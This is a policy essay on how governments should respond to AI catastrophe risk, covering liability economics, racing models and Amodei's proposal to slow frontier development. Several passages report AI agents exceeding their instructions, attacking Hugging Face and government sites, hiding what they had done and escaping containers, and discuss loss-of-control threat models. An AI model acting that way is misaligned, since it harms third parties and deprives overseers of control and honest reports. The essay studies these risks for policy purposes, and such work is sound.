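In Thompson's view, AI might be abnormal because it could improve itself, whereas cars changed the world but never turned themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses". If each model builds a better one, dangerous abilities could appear faster than laws and governments can adapt, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage. Thompson cites Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, who put the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent.

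Kapoor and Narayanan quote more of Thompson's argument in their reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He points out that AI develops abilities its makers did not expect, and he fears that it will quickly become dangerous in many new fields. He can understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and having the government stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. He concludes that AI is abnormal, but Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he never specifies the restrictions he wants.

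They expect jobs to change slowly because businesses must reorganise their work around a new tool. They add that an attacker doesn't have to wait for this reorganisation, so steady employment is no evidence that AI is safe from misuse. Their confidence about misuse depends on whether society can strengthen its defences enough to keep up with attackers.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

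Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect and not harm that anyone has demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse, and members of the public who lose a useful tool.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

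An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The order against Fable 5 had all three. A licensing statute would have the first two. California's disclosure law has mild forms of both, but Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate accept. They consider limits on chip exports a modest intervention. They also consider voluntary testing before release modest, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

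Kapoor and Narayanan worry most that restrictions would escalate. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the basic techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. Ball can answer that he would stop at auditing the largest developers, but the question is harder for someone who wants the government to approve every release.

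In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argued that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. If OpenAI loses control of its agents and they break into another company's servers, OpenAI is much closer to being the wrongdoer than if a customer had planned the attack. By the mark about responsibility, it is therefore easier to justify burdening developers over loss of control than over misuse, which is the reverse of Ball's priorities.

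### Bomb instructions, encryption and software flaws

Supporters of this approach use historical cases to argue that governments often seek restrictions they later regret. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and left everyone else free to publish.

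The American government also tried to restrict encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Officials argued that it would help criminals hide from the police. They imposed export controls, proposed a built-in way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

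The third case is the closest to today's cyber problem. For years, anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask why language models, which add to those tools, should need exceptional treatment. They admit that during earlier changes teenagers could, for a short time, bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

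They mention one counterexample, in which terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped bring about an expansion of FBI surveillance that the public accepted.

### Stronger defences need an active state

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative would require a lot of government work. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices, most of which can't do this for themselves. They also want rewards for people who report flaws, including flaws outside technology companies' products. The federal government would have to pass laws, find money, get its agencies to cooperate, build early-warning systems and spread information quickly to the organisations at risk.

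Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Washington is bad at funding and coordinating defences. Too many people can block a decision, and procedure slows the rest. An order against an AI company looks attractive by comparison, because the president can issue it alone and the company that built the model bears the cost. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from these defences. A version of Thierer's complaint about government therefore applies to Kapoor and Narayanan's plan. If Congress can't competently fund and coordinate the protection of hospitals, they will stay vulnerable however sound the plan is. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that neglects its defences to impose harsher and less effective restrictions later.

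By September, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed some of their views in response to the year's events. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had given too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyber tasks. They now think there is enough evidence of a coming shift in attackers' favour to justify urgent action. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which brings them closer to Ball's position.

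### Whether the encryption analogy holds for irreversible harm

Encryption is a weak precedent for irreversible harms such as a deliberate epidemic. If officials in the 1990s had been right about the dangers of encryption, the damage would have come mostly as separate crimes, and Congress could have responded after the first few. The government's actual mistake was to restrict encryption too much, and it could correct that.

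The comparison with encryption partly holds, because nobody can recall encryption code or an open-weight model once it is public. That was tolerable for encryption because the worst plausible result was bearable. Whether the same is true of a given AI model depends on what people could do with it, and we can't learn that from the history of encryption.

The free flaw-finding tools are a better guide to many cyberattacks, because engineers can repair software and restore data from backups, although a long enough hospital shutdown would kill patients. Biological attacks are harder to deal with, because nobody can fix the human body as quickly as software. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can still intervene after the attacker has the information. They suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology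 products and closer tracking of dangerous materials. If these checks worked, they would stop an attack before anyone fell ill, which would answer the objection about irreversible harm.

But compulsory screening would also be precautionary and would burden suppliers who had harmed nobody, which are two of the essay's own three marks. It may still be a better policy than restricting models if it costs less and stops more attacks, but showing that requires evidence about both measures.

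Their September essay contains another possible answer, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done. If small failures reliably come before large ones, society can learn from the small ones in time, much as it did with earlier technologies. The evidence comes from AI agents breaking into computers, where investigators could study what the agents had done. But a person planning a biological attack would want to keep failed attempts secret, so others might not learn of any attempt until one succeeds.

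## The case that catastrophic misuse is too narrow a ground

Some critics want the state to do more than Ball would allow because AI already hurts people in ordinary ways, through fraud, injury to users, discrimination and lost work. Others want it to do more because AI systems might escape human control while companies race to build them, which could be worse than anything a criminal would do with a model. The two groups often reject each other's views and sometimes want opposite policies.

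### Harms that are already happening

Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack is hypothetical, but Kolt (2024) could already cite chatbots that had promoted self-harm in medical settings and trading algorithms that had caused financial turmoil. The incentives behind such harms are similar. If a lender's software wrongly turns down applicants from one neighbourhood, the lender loses a little business, while the applicants lose the chance to buy a home. Few of them will sue, because few will learn why they were refused. The lender therefore has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as a developer facing a catastrophe, and nobody has to guess whether this kind of harm will occur.

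Ball can answer that courts and legislators have time to respond to harms that occur one at a time. The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks the AI companies are trying to prevent that response. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she notes that the companies warn of mass destruction while asking for a ban on state enforcement, a new federal agency to license large models, and immunity from the antitrust laws against collusion. She compares this to Section 230, the American statute that has shielded internet platforms from many lawsuits for thirty years. In her view, companies find a new regulator much easier to control than old laws. If Congress passed a narrow law on catastrophes and overrode state law in exchange, fraud victims could have less protection than they do now.

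In *The Myth of Inevitability*, published in *Just Security*, David Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts on AI, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. Well-being covers far more than surviving an attack. *Call for State Regulation of AI* also quotes his argument that decentralised American federalism is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Rubenstein thus sees a safeguard in what Thierer describes as a patchwork of red tape.

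In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer Butterick (2026) says that stories about rogue AIs designing a supervirus mainly express fear and don't point to any realistic change in policy. He does find it plausible that AI systems will break out of their containers, and says they already do. He represents plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright cases over AI training, so he has his own reasons to want attention on present harms.

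### How much existing law covers

Much of what these critics want is already law. American consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive practices whether or not a company uses AI. An employer who illegally discriminates is liable even if software chose whom to reject, and someone injured by a chatbot can sue its maker. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable. Her complaint is more about enforcement than about gaps in the statutes. Kolt also found that documented harms were receiving far more resources than large-scale ones such as risks to critical infrastructure. California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, so the imbalance may have shrunk.

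Teachout agrees that existing law can do a great deal. She wants to strengthen it by giving individuals more rights to sue and whistleblowers better protection, and then to add safety laws. She also expects existing law to deter catastrophes, arguing that if a company had to tell investors its product might destroy civilisation, they wouldn't fund the product and the company wouldn't build it. Anthropic's flotation seems to count against this prediction, because investors bought the shares after its chief executive had warned publicly of catastrophic damage. Teachout could answer that courts and legislatures have let liability law grow too weak to frighten investors.

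Existing law works worst where victims can't see what happened to them, as in the lending example. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) suggests taxing AI companies for harms such as misinformation and racial bias. This wouldn't depend on victims suing, but somebody would still have to measure the harm. Nielsen also distrusts people who worry about distant AI risks but dismiss present ones, and doubts that anyone unwilling to limit immediate harms would handle later ones properly.

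Job loss is a different kind of problem. American labour law makes large employers give notice of mass layoffs, but it generally lets them replace staff with software. The incentive argument doesn't clearly apply either, since the wages a worker loses are money that the employer saves or passes on to customers in lower prices. There are good reasons to help that worker, including fairness and the difficulty of insuring against the loss of a profession. But these are reasons for unemployment pay or retraining, and they would be just as strong if AI companies had perfect incentives.

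### Dangers that need no attacker

The best evidence for the loss-of-control objection came in the summer of 2026. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the AI systems that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States were still in development or testing, so no rule about what companies may release would have prevented the attacks. They cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong.

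This is a strong objection to laws that deal only with release and misuse. It is a weaker objection to Ball's scheme, because his auditors would look at models that a company uses internally. But a company could pass such an audit while moving dangerously fast, and if it slows down, its rivals can overtake it.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

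His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he gives no calculation to support this. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same incident reassuring because it came to light while the agents were still fairly harmless. Whether such a warning is reassuring depends on how fast the next models improve.

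Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, so he believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He would not stop companies from training models. His plan has three steps:

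- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
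- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports, partly from Reuters, that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

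Some people want far more intervention. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the most important thing was to "fully arrest" the development of dangerous superintelligent AI, according to openparliament.ca. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

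### The suspicion of a commercial motive

Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with his September essay within hours. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a public statement supporting the idea, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

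Trent reads the essay as marketing. He notes that it followed an Anthropic report on misuse of its models and a researcher's resignation from the company over the danger of human extinction, and he regards existential risk as what Anthropic sells. In his view, slowing AI development at the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition.

Karpf makes a more careful case. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation. He also thinks each proposal favours Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. Like Ball, Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects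 that an evaluator who sits beside its employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for a job there.

Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November he included them in his outline for a statute. So Karpf's point about enforcement applies mainly to the voluntary version, though his worry about pay would remain under any law that didn't specify who employs the evaluators. The suspicion of a motive is harder to test. Parekh reports from Reuters that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a rule that suits Anthropic could still make everyone safer.

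The two groups of critics also disagree about the plan's second step. Amodei admits that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Teachout thinks that companies can share safety information without an antitrust exemption, and that an exemption would let them form a cartel too powerful for liability law to discipline. A waiting period set by statute would avoid part of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law and would not need a private agreement.

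### How far a catastrophe argument can lead

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and a few people in every country would have used the bomb.

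His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

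Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today. Reducing their number helps less than one would expect, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is a reduction of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it removes about 5 per cent of the risk. If the uncertainty spans three orders, it removes about 10 per cent. Bostrom also gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent.

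Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing, and in some cases strong global government, would protect a world with a black ball in it. To show what that might involve, he describes a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert an officer to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Because they might have only days or hours of warning, governments would have to build the system before they knew they needed it. Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

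Bostrom doesn't recommend the system. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, says he has given only one consideration among many, and suggests starting with modest steps such as closer checks on laboratory staff and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But his argument is a problem for Ball, who objects to taking rogue AI seriously partly because it would lead to worldwide surveillance and something close to global government. Bostrom's argument leads to the same outcome from human misuse, the danger that Ball accepts as a ground for state action. If anyone could run a model at home that made mass killing easy, auditing a few large developers would not be enough. Ball's exception stays small only if AI never makes mass killing that easy, or if he sets a limit on state power that holds even when the danger is extreme.

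### Replies to Bostrom

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but suspects there are better ways out than Bostrom's. He points out that a discovery that would ruin one society might be bearable in another that had prepared for it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire service, and a disease is less dangerous to people who are already immune. Nielsen would therefore try to make markets and liberal institutions favour protective technologies over dangerous ones. He expects this to take deliberate effort, because safety is often a public good.

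He also asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty as well as life. Apple, he writes, knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet such companies have done less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. Apple is a weak precedent for state surveillance, though, because it has no power to arrest people. He sees plenty of room for improvement because past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, and faced no real competition, but he admits that he has no design to offer.

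In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom waits too long to act, and that researchers should map possible technologies to spot the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. He adds that oppressive government itself produces people who want to destroy civilisation. His main example is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the cruelty of the Cultural Revolution turns a scientist against the human race. The fear is plausible, but Bostrom's arithmetic weakens it. If halving the number of would-be destroyers does little good, doubling it does correspondingly little harm, so surveillance would have to multiply them many times over to defeat its purpose. The freedom tag's effect on everyone else is a better objection to it.

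### What the three positions share

Supporters of Ball's exception, of markets and stronger defences, and of broader regulation all accept some role for the state against concrete catastrophic threats, even if for Thierer that means little more than voluntary testing and help for defenders. They would also all let ordinary law go on dealing with ordinary harms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would have a federal safety law override state law only on the safety functions it covers, leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states. Each camp also fears regulatory capture. Ball worries about unions and professional lobbies, Thierer about large companies that can afford the paperwork, and Teachout and Karpf about the AI companies themselves.

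They disagree about whether developers would take enough care without compulsion. Thierer largely trusts developers' self-interest, while Amodei, who runs an AI company, says that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom. Teachout would rely on lawsuits, which Ball thinks judges and juries are unfit to decide. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend first on hospitals and power grids, while Amodei would slow the development of models. These disagreements depend on how much damage AI could soon help people do, how likely it is to do such damage by itself, and whether a government that gains new powers to guard against a catastrophe will use them only for that purpose.

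## Why a company may spend too little on preventing a catastrophe

Long before frontier AI existed, economists studied the incentive gap that Ball describes. Their models show roughly how far a company's spending on prevention would fall short and what the shortfall depends on.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) examined how people behave when they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the damage were $30,000. He may also take up risky activities that he ought to avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. In his model of strict liability, people whose wealth is below a certain level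 take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

In Shavell's model, the injurer always ends up in court but may be unable to pay for all the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* treats cases where the injurer is never brought to court as a separate problem, which it calls the disappearing defendant. An AI developer might benefit from both problems. After a cyberattack, investigators might never learn which model the attackers used, or a court might blame only the attackers.

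A short calculation combines the two problems. Let p₀ be the chance of a disaster if the company does nothing to prevent it, L the loss to society, W the most the company can lose, and q the chance that a court holds the company liable. Suppose spending x dollars on prevention lowers the chance of disaster to p₀·e^(−x/k). Each k dollars then removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk, so the first dollars spent reduce the risk most.

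Society wants the total of prevention costs and expected harm, x + p₀·e^(−x/k)·L, to be as small as possible. Another dollar is worth spending while it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. That stops being true at

x = k·ln(p₀·L/k),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The company does the same sum with qW, the loss it expects to suffer if the disaster happens, in place of L. It spends

x = k·ln(p₀·q·W/k),

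or nothing if that is negative. While both amounts are positive, the company underspends by k·ln(L/(qW)). The initial chance of disaster doesn't appear in this last formula, because a higher chance raises both amounts equally.

### A worked example

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, models Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack numerically. The company is worth $800 billion, but much of that value is goodwill, which would disappear in a crisis, so Baker assumes that a loss of $400 billion would bankrupt it. He sets the initial chance of the attack at 1 in 10,000. His results imply that each $20 million spent on prevention cuts the risk by a factor of ten, which makes k about $8.7 million.

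| Case | Spending on prevention | Remaining chance of disaster | Remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $35.2 million | 1 in 576,000 | $8.7 million |
| Company can lose $400 billion and is sure to be liable | $13.3 million | 1 in 46,000 | $109 million |
| Company can lose $875 billion and is sure to be liable | $20 million | 1 in 101,000 | $50 million |
| Company can lose $400 billion, with a 10 per cent chance of liability | nothing | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million |

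Baker gives the remaining harm in the second case as $122 million, which appears to include the $13.3 million the company spends. In that case, spending another $22 million on prevention would avert about $100 million of expected harm. The company doesn't spend it because nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

The third case updates the example using Anthropic's value after its first day of trading in November 2026. The Associated Press put that value at roughly $1.75 trillion, half of which is $875 billion. A company with more to lose takes more care, but each doubling of W adds only about $6 million to its spending. The chance of liability can matter more, because Baker's company spends nothing once that chance falls below about 22 per cent.

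These dollar figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much spending a given sum reduces the risk. If a tenfold cut in risk cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the best amount for society would be about $152 million, and the company would still spend nothing. The gap therefore matters most for expensive precautions, such as delaying the release of a lucrative model for several months, which could cost a company far more than $200 million.

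Baker also considers whether spending compelled by a regulator would be less efficient than voluntary spending. Suppose that every dollar beyond the company's own $13.3 million does half as much good. The best level of total spending for society then rises to about $45 million, and the remaining expected harm doubles to about $17 million. Requiring the extra spending would still be worthwhile in this example, but an inefficient regulator would waste part of the gain.

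The discussion so far has assumed strict liability, under which a company pays whenever a court connects it to the disaster. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only reduces its chance of having to pay. The incentive is still too weak in Baker's example, where proper care costs $35.2 million. A company that instead spends $13.3 million and accepts the remaining risk of ruin, which costs it another $8.7 million on average, expects to pay only $22 million in total. Proper care becomes cheaper only for a company that could lose about $1.84 trillion.

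### Competition between developers

The company Baker considers has no rivals, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys all their businesses. Gan has in mind a catastrophe in which a company loses control of its AI.

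A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay makes disaster sufficiently less likely. Gan calls the required reduction in risk a hurdle. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, the hurdle would be r, the cost of waiting a month for the profits. For a company in a race it is

N·r + κ·(N−1)·π,

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is three times r because a disaster would ruin three businesses and each company counts only its own. The second term is the business that a company hopes to take from its rivals, which is a gain to the winner but not to the industry. With Gan's numbers the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month under a common rule and 8.3 per cent in a race, 33 times as high.

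The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depended on speed, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12 per cent. A common rule would lengthen the time to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 per cent.

Gan's results show how much harm rivalry could do if the danger were as great as he assumes, and are not a forecast. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that pace. When he lowers the danger at full speed to 25 per cent, rivalry for the prize explains an average of 44 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65 per cent.

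The common rule in Gan's model maximises the companies' profits and leaves out the deaths and losses of everyone else. Even companies that coordinated perfectly would therefore take too many risks, for the reason Shavell gives. A disaster caused by misuse might involve only one company's model, and that company's rivals might survive. A company would then have less reason to worry about a rival's carelessness, but just as much reason to race for customers.

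Gan also tests a rule that makes every company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent. The companies put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. The model probably exaggerates how much they would put into research, because its companies earn nothing from serving customers during the race. Still, the result supports the objection that a company could pass one of Ball's audits while moving dangerously fast. Gan makes the same objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed.

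*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Executives with lawyers, shareholders and years to plan may behave differently.

### Safety that outsiders cannot see

Competition can also make companies more careful. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on another company's model compete partly on safety. This competition leads them to invest more in safety, but still less than would be best for companies and customers together.

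Customers can reward a safer product only if they can judge how safe it is. A hospital can test how well a model summarises patient records. It can't easily test whether the model would help a criminal break into another hospital's computers, and it has little reason to pay extra for protection that mostly benefits strangers. A careful developer therefore bears the cost of its care and gets little credit for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

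Developers may also misjudge the danger. If Baker's company believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000, it would spend nothing on prevention. The effect is the same as when courts hold the company liable only a tenth of the time, but the remedy here is better information, which outside testers could provide.

### Prevention as a public good

A company that discovers a better safeguard and publishes it protects its rivals' models too. It can charge customers for a more capable model, but it can't charge everyone the safeguard protects from an attack. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian parliament, develops this point in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He divides technology into dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets reward the first much more than the second.

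Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, find the same imbalance in weapons control. AI could help customs officers spot smuggled equipment or inspectors notice missing nuclear material, but companies get little reward for building such tools. Pan and Cheng suggest taxing AI products by how much they add to the risk from weapons of mass destruction, with credits for companies that help with defence. They admit that governments don't yet know how to measure that risk.

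Leigh's argument applies to governments as well as companies. If one country pays for safer laboratories or earlier detection of outbreaks, every country benefits, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster, because voters never see it. People not yet born, who have the most to lose from human extinction, can't vote or sue. Free-riding between countries should be a smaller problem for less extreme disasters. If the American government protects American banks from a cyberattack, for example, most of the benefit stays in the United States.

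### The cost-benefit case for public spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a government that cared only about its own citizens should pay for prevention. They consider a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

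Their calculation has three steps:

1. With a world population under 9 billion, such an event would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
2. Government agencies put a value on a life by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
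3. If the benefit comes only after ten years and loses 7 per cent of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

That benefit is well above the cost, even without counting benefits to foreigners. About 80 per cent of it goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. If they also use the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits rise to more than 20 times the cost.

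The argument depends on the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible versions of the coming decade and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error.

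The argument for the pandemic measures is better grounded, because it doesn't require guessing the odds of an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. But nearly all the money in the package would go on defences against disease, and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The argument therefore supports disease surveillance much more strongly than it supports new rules on AI companies.

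### Whether developers would suffer enough themselves

A catastrophe would hurt the developer too. The formula already counts the loss of the company, but its executives might also die in a deliberate epidemic. A reader commenting on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist who fears that AI will probably kill everyone, asked why a chief executive who values his own survival would keep paying to develop superintelligence if he thinks it is close and dangerous.

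According to the essay, a company that slows down expects others to overtake it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When there are enough competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this is because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so the company may as well try to win.

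Self-interest can sometimes produce restraint, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose profits both end for good if disaster strikes. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible development, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to race:

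- If the danger is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms won't keep to a safe pace.
- Between that level and (1−g)α, they may settle into either racing or restraint. Both would generally be better off with restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above (1−g)α, a firm gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

The objection is therefore partly right. Fear of ruin can restrain companies that face a large danger themselves. It restrains them much less when a disaster is very unlikely but would cost outsiders trillions, the kind Ball has in mind. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build up a lead before the other responds. Disclosure rules might reduce this problem.

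Companies also have reason to be careful because damage to their reputation can hurt them well before bankruptcy. Customers may leave after reading a newspaper report, without waiting for a court to decide who was to blame. But this mainly raises the chance that a company will lose something, not the most it can lose, which is its entire value.

Suppose Baker's company has only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything in court, but would certainly lose $100 billion from departing customers. It would then spend about $3.5 million on prevention instead of nothing, which is still only a tenth of what society wants it to spend. Concern for reputation should do more to prevent small failures, which happen often enough for customers to compare companies. If some catastrophes have the same causes as small failures, fixing those causes may prevent them too.

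### Benefits that the company isn't paid for

Companies also aren't paid for all the benefits their products provide. A doctor who saves an hour a day with a cheap subscription gains much more than the developer earns from her. If the public receives large benefits that it doesn't pay for, companies may develop too little AI, and a policy based only on the harm companies don't pay for will make this worse.

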